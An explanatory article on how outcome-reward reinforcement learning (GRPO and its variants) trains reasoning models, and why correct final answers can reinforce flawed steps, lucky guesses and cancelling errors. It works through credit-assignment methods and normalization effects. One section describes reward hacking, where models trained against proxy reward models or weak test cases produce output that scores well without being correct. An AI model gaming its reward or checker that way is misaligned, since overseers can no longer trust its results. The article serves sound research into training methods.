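# How correct final answers reinforce flawed reasoning when language models are trained on outcomes

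## How language models are trained on the correctness of final answers

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a solution, often thousands of words long, before they give an answer. Developers build much of this ability with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward behavior that earned higher rewards. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer. This is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the final answer is judged correct. Training on outcome rewards from an automatic checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check ignores the working, so a solution with a flawed step can receive the same reward as one without errors.

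Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 17 pencils and hands out 20 pencils. How many remain? One solution calculates 6 × 10 = 60, 6 × 7 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102, and 102 − 20 = 82. Another starts with the same two multiplications but continues with 60 + 42 = 112 and 112 − 20 = 82. The second solution adds 10 too many and then subtracts 10 too many, so its errors cancel and it also reaches the correct answer. A checker that compares only the last line with the reference answer gives both solutions a reward of 1.

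### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This mapping from text to probabilities is the policy, and training changes it by changing the model's weights. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written, an action is the next token, and appending that token produces the next state.

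Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 32 questions per step to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, or 512 per step. A complete solution, including both reasoning and answer, is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. Rollouts in a group differ because the software draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. The researchers used a prompt that instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, but they set no rules for what the reasoning should contain.

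The answer checker is the rule, program or model that determines whether a final answer earns the reward. For mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues required the model to give its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. A rule then compared it with the reference answer and assigned a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They checked answers to programming problems with a set of test cases. The model also received a second reward, of equal weight, for using the tags correctly. The team left mathematical proofs out of the data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

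A reward of 1 is more informative when the model rarely solves the problem than when it solves it nearly every time, so training compares each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the model usually earns on that prompt. The advantage measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline. Under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before 2024, a second network called the value model or critic learned to estimate the baseline, and it was typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model and calculates the baseline from the group of rollouts for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this saves roughly half of the training memory and compute.

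For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pencil problem and four of them end in 82. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from that mean, so every squared deviation is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. An incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

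The advantages don't depend on the choice of 1 and 0 as rewards. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the same group, the mean is then 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. Some later versions, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

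Suppose the solution with the cancelling errors is one of the four that end in 82. Its advantage is +1, the same as that of the solutions with sound reasoning, and GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in the rollout, including those in the incorrect step 60 + 42 = 112.

### From advantage to changed weights

The advantage enters the model through the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that expected reward rises. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

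$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Shen and colleagues start from the expected reward, which is each possible solution's probability times its reward, summed over all solutions. There are too many solutions to enumerate, but the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This identity turns the derivative of the sum into an average over solutions sampled from the model. For each sampled token, the derivative of its log probability gives the direction that makes the token more probable, and the reward sets the size of the change.

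Subtracting the baseline from the reward makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its expected direction. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when the weights change, the changes in those probabilities add up to zero. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token therefore cancels out on average. When the advantage replaces the raw reward, a positive advantage makes every token of the rollout more probable in its context, and a negative one makes every token less probable.

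GRPO adds two limits on how far the policy can move. Its full objective, which the training software maximizes, starts from a score for token $t$ of rollout $i$:

$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ c(\rho_{i,t})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, and $c(\rho_{i,t})$ is the same ratio with a floor of $1-\varepsilon$ and a ceiling of $1+\varepsilon$. The software averages the scores over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts of the group. From that average, $\bar{s}$, it subtracts a penalty, so that each prompt contributes

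$$\bar{s} - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The two policies in the ratio differ because developers update the model several times on each batch of rollouts. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the model had been updated 15 times on the earlier batches before it trained on the last one.

Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. A positive advantage then gives no incentive to raise the probability above 0.12, and a negative one gives no incentive to lower it below 0.08. For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the team set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold and sets no lower limit. The team reports that a lower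 value can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty measured drift from a recent checkpoint rather than from the starting model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* later reported that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

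Clipping limits how fast the model changes, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model, but neither depends on whether the reasoning is correct. Both apply to the token "112" in the same way as to "102". The penalty could protect sound reasoning only to the extent that the reference model already reasoned soundly. After the update, the changed model generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way for 10,400 steps.

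### Flawed positives and mistakes by the checker

The pencil solution with the two slips is a flawed positive: a rollout whose final answer is correct but whose reasoning contains at least one invalid step. Ding and colleagues define it formally. Let a rollout consist of steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and end in the answer $\hat{a}$, and let $a^*$ be the true answer. The rollout is a flawed positive if

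$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad x_t \text{ is logically invalid for some } t \in \{1, \dots, n\}$$

A flawed positive is a rollout that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. This can happen when errors cancel out, but in the examples in *FAPO*, the model guesses the answer or skips steps in the argument. *FAPO* found that flawed positives made up 20 to 40 percent of correct rollouts in the three models it examined.

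Reasoning models often write a false step, notice the error, and redo the step. Taken literally, the formula counts such a rollout as flawed, even though the false step plays no part in the final argument. Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many of the models they tried as detectors objected too strongly to trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction. The flaws that matter for training are invalid steps that the answer depends on and missing steps that it needed.

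A flawed positive is easy to confuse with a false positive, all the more because *FAPO* abbreviates "flawed positive" to FP. A false positive is a mistake by the answer checker, which accepts a wrong answer. A false negative is the opposite mistake, the rejection of a right one. The pencil problem can produce all of them:

| What the rollout does | Final answer | Reward | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
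| Computes 102 − 20 and answers 82 | Right | 1 | Sound solution |
| Computes 112 − 20 and answers 82 | Right | 1 | Flawed positive |
| Answers 182, and the checker only searches for the characters "82" | Wrong | 1 | False positive |
| Answers "eighty-two", and the checker only accepts digits | Right | 0 | False negative |

Better answer checking would fix the errors in the last two rows but not the flawed positive, where the checker correctly accepted the final answer, 82.

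### Why developers reward outcomes

An alternative is to score individual reasoning steps with a process reward model, also called a step scorer. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, tried one alongside outcome rewards. Most large training runs for reasoning nevertheless used outcome rewards, for practical reasons.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls these scores a proxy at best. A language model trained hard against a proxy tends to find text that scores well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Verma (2026) describes it in *What Broke & Why*,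 replaces the reward model with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

*DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with a learned reward model, which scored 64 solutions to each question. The training raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition-level problems. A year later, Guo and colleagues dropped the reward model for reasoning tasks and computed rewards only with rules. They had seen reward hacking in large-scale training with neural reward models, whether those scored outcomes or steps, and retraining such models takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. Another reason the team left the reasoning unconstrained was their hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, and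 that it would find better ones if nobody prescribed any.

Outcome rewards also take little human work, because any question with a known answer can be used and no one has to write or grade a solution. A 2022 comparison, summarized in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), found that training on outcomes alone needs few labels but often yields "flaky" reasoning. The questions that take the least work are also the easiest to get right without reasoning. The data for DeepSeek-R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

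Outcome rewards are hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, whereas process reward models are learned and so can be biased or exploited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names one failure mode for RLVR, solutions that pass the check without being genuinely correct, and gives weak test cases for code as an example. This description covers false positives. Whether it also covers a correct answer of 82 that rests on 112 − 20, which equals 92, depends on what "genuinely correct" means. A rule that checks only the last line can't detect this kind of error.

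Developers still reward models for correct final answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for separate domains with GRPO, then merging them into one. Where answers are easy to verify, the reward usually comes from simple rules or test cases. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, however, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, call the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". For proofs, where the argument itself has to be correct, they trained a verifier to read and score it.

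## How a single reward is spread over the steps of a solution

A solution earns one reward but consists of many steps, and some of them did more for the result than others. Researchers call the problem of dividing the reward among them credit assignment. Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of what a step deserves. Write $V(s)$ for the chance that the current model reaches the right answer when it continues from the partial solution $s$. If a step takes the solution from $s$ to $s'$, its true advantage is

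$$A(s \to s') = V(s') - V(s)$$

A step that raises the chance of success, $V$, from 0.5 to 0.8 has a true advantage of 0.3. However, $V$ is hard to determine. PPO's value model estimates it after every token, but GRPO has no such model.

### Why every token gets the same advantage

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that GRPO's uniform credit follows from its outcome reward and its baseline. A token can't influence rewards that came before it, so policy gradient methods usually credit each token only with later rewards. Shen and colleagues show that leaving out the earlier rewards changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. An outcome reward comes only at the end, so there are no earlier rewards to leave out, and the reward still to come is $R_i$ at every token.

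The baseline could still tell the tokens apart. Ideally, training would subtract $V$ of the text written so far, which changes from token to token. GRPO has only the mean reward of the group, which estimates $V$ at a single point, the bare prompt. The advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$, before division by the standard deviation, is therefore

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j \quad \text{for every } t$$

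Neither term on the right depends on $t$. The standard deviation doesn't either, so the result is still the same for every $t$ after dividing by it. GRPO compares whole rollouts with each other and makes no comparison within a rollout.

Consider a tank that holds 64 liters and loses 16. What percentage is left? One solution has five steps, of which the second is invalid: it crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. Canceling digits is not a rule of arithmetic, but 16/64 happens to equal 1/4, and the solution ends in the right answer, 75 percent. The same method applied to a tank of 24 liters that loses 12 turns 12/24 into 1/4 and again gives 75 percent, where the right answer is 50. Suppose that the model solves each problem half of the time and that its chance of success develops like this:

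| Step | 16 of 64: chance after the step | Change | 12 of 24: chance after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |
| 1. Write the share lost as a fraction | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Cross out the shared digit, leaving 1/4 | 0.95 | +0.35 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 3. Subtract from 1, leaving 3/4 | 0.98 | +0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4. Convert to 0.75 | 0.99 | +0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
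| 5. Answer 75 percent | 1.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

If half of each group succeeds, GRPO gives all five steps an advantage of +1 in the first problem and −1 in the second. In the first, it reinforces the crossing-out as strongly as the correct setup in step 1. In the second, it makes that correct setup less likely, even though it had helped. The changes in each column add up to 0.5 for the first problem and −0.5 for the second, which is the reward minus the starting chance of success. A method with exact values of $V$ would divide this total among the steps. GRPO instead gives each step the full total, rescaled to +1 or −1.

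### Why the credit is still right on average

A step appears in many rollouts over the course of training, and its credit differs from one to the next. Take all rollouts that reach the partial solution $s$ and then take the step to $s'$. A fraction $V(s')$ of them succeed, so the step's average credit is $V(s')$ minus the baseline $V(x)$, where $x$ is the bare prompt. This splits into two parts:

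$$V(s') - V(x) = \big[V(s') - V(s)\big] + \big[V(s) - V(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the step's true advantage. The second depends only on what the model wrote before the step, so it is the same for every possible next step. Like a baseline, it cancels out of the average update. Mishra and colleagues derive the same split for tasks with several turns and call the second bracket a bias, though it distorts only the credit given to individual steps, not the average update.

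The group mean causes a smaller distortion. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that GRPO includes a rollout's own reward in its baseline, which biases the gradient. If training only subtracts the mean, the effect is mild, because every advantage is multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, or 15/16 in a group of 16, and the direction of the average update stays the same.

The averaging takes a lot of data, however. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes credit for whole rollouts as unbiased but imprecise. A model that writes thousands of tokens will almost never produce the same partial solution twice, so the errors in credit must cancel across similar steps in different solutions. They can cancel only to the extent that the network treats those steps as similar. In a single update, most of the credit a step receives is noise from the rest of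 its rollout.

### Useful steps and valid steps

Even with unlimited data, the average credit a step receives tends toward its true advantage, which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. This measures how useful the step is, regardless of whether it is logically valid. In the 64-liter problem, the invalid step of crossing out the digits has a true advantage of +0.35, the highest of the five steps. A valid step can have a negative advantage, for instance when it starts a correct but laborious calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

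Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make this exact in a simplified model of reasoning. At each position, their model picks one operation from a fixed list, and training reinforces the sequences that end in a verified answer. Whether an operation becomes more or less likely depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{operation chosen})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{operation not chosen})}$$

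On average, training reinforces the operation when $\rho$ is above 1 and suppresses it when $\rho$ is below 1. If the other ways of continuing the 64-liter solution after step 1 succeed half the time, crossing out the digits has a ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The ratio depends on both the model and the problem. A weak model may reach the correct answer so rarely after a correct step that the step brings no advantage. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training can then settle on a wrong sequence of operations.

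Whether a flawed method persists thus depends on how often it gives the right answer across the training problems. Crossing out digits should disappear if the problems are varied, because it works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators, apart from trivial cases such as 10/20. Other shortcuts fail much less often. Assuming that a pattern in the first few cases continues, or that a maximum lies at the symmetric point, gives the right answer to many competition problems. If such a shortcut succeeds more often than the model's attempts at a proof, training on outcomes favors the shortcut.

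### Regenerating the last tenth of a solution

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how much of a reward comes from luck at the end of a solution. They had two reasoning models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, solve mathematics problems from the public DAPO dataset, on which the answer checker was nearly perfect. They kept the first 90 percent of each thinking trace (the reasoning a model writes before its final response), had the model continue from there several times, and recorded how often the continuations were right. They sorted the results by the correctness and length of the original rollout and by problem difficulty.

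When the original solution was correct, short and on a hard problem, only 74 percent of the continuations were correct. Qian and colleagues conclude that GRPO would reinforce low-quality text here, which goes a little further than the measurement supports. If the first 90 percent of a solution gives a 74 percent chance of success, that chance doesn't depend on how the original ended, so a rate below 100 percent is expected whenever the answer was still undecided. The retained reasoning may also have been sound but unfinished. The figure does show that these rollouts received full reward for an outcome that the first 90 percent of their reasoning did not guarantee.

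The opposite mismatch also appeared. Continuations from incorrect rollouts often reached the right answer, so GRPO lowers the probability of much reasoning that was on the right track. Both mismatches were largest for short rollouts. This matters for developers who add a bonus for brevity, because the short correct solutions that earn the bonus are the most likely to have been right by chance.

Double-rollout training replaces each rollout's reward with the average reward of eight such continuations. A correct guess at the end of an inconclusive trace then earns less than 1, and a promising trace with a wrong ending earns more than 0. If a rollout with a wrong answer has a positive advantage, the method trains on one of its correct continuations instead. The continuations are short, so the procedure only about doubles the compute for generating rollouts.

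With Nemotron, the method reached 95.4 percent on the 2026 AIME, against 91.5 for GRPO and 91.9 for GRPO with 128 rollouts per problem instead of 16. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is about one problem, and the team picked each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the same tests. Results in programming were mixed. On one of two coding tests, Nemotron scored 70.7 percent with double rollouts and 70.9 with plain GRPO. The results also depended on where the trace was cut. Keeping a quarter of the trace or less made the model worse than before training, because the continuations then mostly reflected how hard the problem was. Keeping 99 percent removed most of the gain on the 2026 AIME, because the kept text often already contained the answer.

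The last result also shows that the method can miss flawed positives. If the cut in the 64-liter solution comes after step 4, every continuation starts with 0.75 already in the text and answers 75 percent, so the rollout keeps its full reward. Regeneration exposes only guesses that come after the cut, because every continuation inherits any lucky result from before it. The method still gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage.

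### Estimating what each step contributed

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, applies the same idea to every step. A language model can resume from any point in a text, so VinePPO estimates $V$ at a given point by having the model finish the solution several times from there and counting the successes (Monte Carlo estimation). It divides each rollout into steps at line breaks and punctuation, samples nine continuations from each boundary, and credits every token in a step with the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. The model doesn't train on the continuations used to estimate $V$.

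The estimates are right on average but noisy. When the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from nine samples has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to 0.24. That is larger than most of the effects to be measured, because on MATH most steps barely changed the chance of success and a few accounted for most of the change. PPO's value model was even less accurate, performing near chance for most of training at picking the best of five possible next steps. This may explain why dropping the value model hurt GRPO so little.

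VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models trained, which had 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, and it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. The solutions in these runs had at most 1,024 tokens. Qian and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for the long traces of current reasoning models.

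Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) reduces the number of points to measure. Guo, Xu and colleagues end a segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a low probability, since the solution could have gone another way at these tokens. They assign each segment's credit only to these uncertain tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 56.7 percent with SPO and 45.7 percent with GRPO. When the team kept GRPO's uniform credit but restricted it to the uncertain tokens, accuracy reached 53.6 percent, so most of the improvement did not require estimating what each segment contributed.

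For longer solutions, SPO grows a tree in which each partial solution branches six ways, and it uses the branches both to assign credit and as training data. With a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of about 2,000 tokens per solution, SPO scored 73.6 percent on 500 MATH problems, compared with 62.0 percent for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SPO scored 84.8 percent and GRPO 84.0, so the finer credit mainly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

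Neither VinePPO nor SPO distinguishes a valid step from a lucky one. Both estimate the changes in the table above, so in the 64-liter problem they would give the crossing-out step +0.35 and the correct steps almost nothing. The lucky step would receive a larger share of the credit than under GRPO. They do better than GRPO when the same step fails, as in the 24-liter problem, because they penalize it promptly and spare the correct setup before it.

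Work on step scorers tests this directly, because developers often train these models on steps labeled with Monte Carlo continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared step scorers trained on three kinds of labels. It tested them on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. Training on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels gave an average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, of 40.1 out of 100. Labels from a language model that judged the steps of the same solutions gave 46.5, and a smaller set of 264,000 samples with human labels gave 56.5. Continuations can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, so *SCAN* (2025) describes Monte Carlo labels as estimates of the completing model's potential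 rather than of the step's correctness.

### Reweighting tokens without new solutions

Generating continuations takes a lot of compute, so some methods redistribute a rollout's advantage using only the text already generated. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) first tested whether a model's own probabilities show which tokens deserve credit. For 400 solutions, they recomputed the probability of every token twice, once with a note in the prompt that the solution was correct and brilliant, and once with a note that it was wrong and terrible. If the model could recognize good and bad steps this way, the two notes should push token probabilities in opposite directions.

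Of the tokens that shifted noticeably under both notes, 91 to 96 percent shifted in the same direction under one as under the other. The large shifts fell on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while the digits and operators that make up the calculation hardly shifted. He and colleagues then used the direction of the shift to decide whether to reinforce a token, which reversed the sign of the advantage for 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens. Training collapsed within about 30 updates.

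Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR) therefore ignores the direction of the shift and uses only its size. Tokens with small shifts keep a weight of 1, and the weight of the others falls toward 0.8 as the shift grows. CSCR then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within the rollout and multiplies each by the rollout's advantage. It needs extra passes to score the text but no extra solutions. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6 percent with CSCR and 36.7 percent with GRPO, while Qwen3-4B scored 68.3 percent with CSCR and 65.0 percent with GRPO. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because giving the sensitive tokens slightly more weight also improved on GRPO, though by less, and lowering their weight by half or more made training collapse. Qwen3-1.7B also wrote longer solutions under CSCR than under GRPO, which may account for some of its gain.

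CSCR can't detect a lucky step, because the answer checker alone determines whether a rollout's credit is positive or negative. The same is true of every scheme that splits one advantage using nonnegative weights, and *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) writes these schemes in a common form. Such weights can reduce an invalid step's credit in a successful solution, but they can't make it negative. In the 64-liter solution, the "1/4" that results from the crossing-out consists of digits and an operator, which CSCR tends to leave at full weight.

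### Errors that the model later corrects

Suppose that the model crosses out the 2s in 12/24 to get 1/4, notices that 12 is half of 24, and corrects its answer to 50 percent. GRPO reinforces all of these steps equally, although their true advantages differ. The error lowers the chance of success and the correction restores it. If the model catches this kind of error nine times out of ten, both changes are small. They also cancel, so the model gains nothing on average by making an error and then correcting it. With enough continuations, VinePPO would give the error a small penalty and the correction a small reward.

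*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead judges steps by validity, counting a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so they count as wrong too, even those in which the model corrects the mistake. This convention works for finding the first error in a solution, but rewards based on it would not reinforce corrections.

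Reasoning models often state an answer, reconsider and state another. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern in a method called DASH, which compares each stated answer with the reference answer. DASH gives the text between one stated answer and the next positive credit if the next answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong, whatever the final outcome. When a solution finds the right answer and then abandons it, DASH penalizes the text after the right answer and mildly rewards the text before it. Repeated confirmations of the same right answer earn less credit each time.

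DASH raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95 percent under GRPO to 57.48 percent. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO, a variant that normalizes the credit differently, raised the average from 58.13 to 59.45 percent, although the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3 to 47.5 percent. Correct solutions under DASH also contained about twice as many passages in which the model ran into a contradiction and resolved it as those under GRPO.

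DASH can give part of a successful rollout negative credit, for example when the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one and back. When the final answer is right, text before the first stated answer keeps the ordinary positive advantage, so DASH does not penalize the error in the 24-liter solution if 75 percent is the first answer the model states. The 64-liter solution states only one answer, which is correct, so DASH treats it as GRPO does.

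## How length and group normalization change the size of the credit

The answer checker determines whether a rollout's credit is positive or negative, but GRPO also scales that credit in two ways. It divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it averages the token scores over the length of the rollout. Neither step depends on the quality of the reasoning, but together they can reinforce each token of a short lucky guess many times more strongly than each token of a long, sound solution.

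### Dividing by the standard deviation

If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The advantages are then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
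|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

Subtracting the mean already favors rare successes. In a group of eight, it gives a lone correct answer 1.75 times the advantage that each correct answer gets when there are four, and dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 2.65 times. Lone correct answers are common in practice. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) counted them while training a model on 512 problems per step with eight rollouts each. At the first step, 78 of the 323 groups with both right and wrong answers had exactly one right answer. At step 60, 51 of 306 did.

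A lone correct rollout gets a large advantage, but its group does not move the model the most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that each group pushes the model in the direction of the average gradient of its correct rollouts minus the average gradient of its wrong ones. GRPO multiplies this difference by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while the version that doesn't divide by $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\sigma^2$. If the differences are equal in size, a group with one correct answer in eight moves the model 0.66 times as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 0.44 times as far without the division.

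*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called this extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a difficulty bias. The paper proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which removes the divisions by standard deviation and by length.

### What each version maximizes

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. In a large group the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives

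$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

The two sides are equal because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore does gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, averaged over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO does gradient ascent on the success rate itself. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches the same result and notes that statisticians already use this function to make the noise in an estimated proportion nearly independent of the proportion. The identity leaves out clipping, which some researchers use to explain why random rewards can raise scores.

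GRPO weights a small improvement on a problem by the slope of the function. The slope is 2 for a problem the model solves half of the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. In large groups, a gain of one percentage point on the 5 percent problem therefore counts as much as a gain of 2.3 points on the 50 percent problem. In groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.3, because two thirds of the groups for the 5 percent problem contain no correct answer and leave the model unchanged.

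Bay and Yearick estimated the division's effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the update that goes to problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share was 14.3 percent without the division and 17.0 percent with it. The hardest quarter of the simulated problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The simulation represented each problem only by an adjustable success rate, so it did not model whether solutions were sound or flawed.

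Both objectives are highest when the model always answers every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success rate, and they liken choosing between GRPO and the version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification. But the rescaling matters before training reaches that maximum, when a change in the model helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

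### Lucky guesses on hard problems

GRPO gives the most credit per correct rollout when a correct answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning. For example, if a model answers a multiple-choice question with eight options by reasoning soundly 2 percent of the time and guessing at random otherwise, it is right 14.25 percent of the time, and 86 percent of its correct answers are guesses. A group of eight rollouts then contains about one correct answer on average, and if there is exactly one, its advantage is +2.65. If the model instead reasons soundly 80 percent of the time, only 3 percent of its correct answers are guesses, but most rollouts in the group are correct, so each correct one gets an advantage of less than 1.

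Even so, GRPO does not teach the model to guess on the hard question. When all eight rollouts are guesses and one succeeds, the seven failures receive −0.38 each, which together cancel the lucky rollout's +2.65. The update then reinforces whatever happened to distinguish that rollout from the others. Over many groups, guessing gets negative credit, because a guess succeeds 12.5 percent of the time and the average rollout 14.25 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse that sign on a single prompt, but it does make the random update from each lucky guess larger relative to the updates from evenly split groups.

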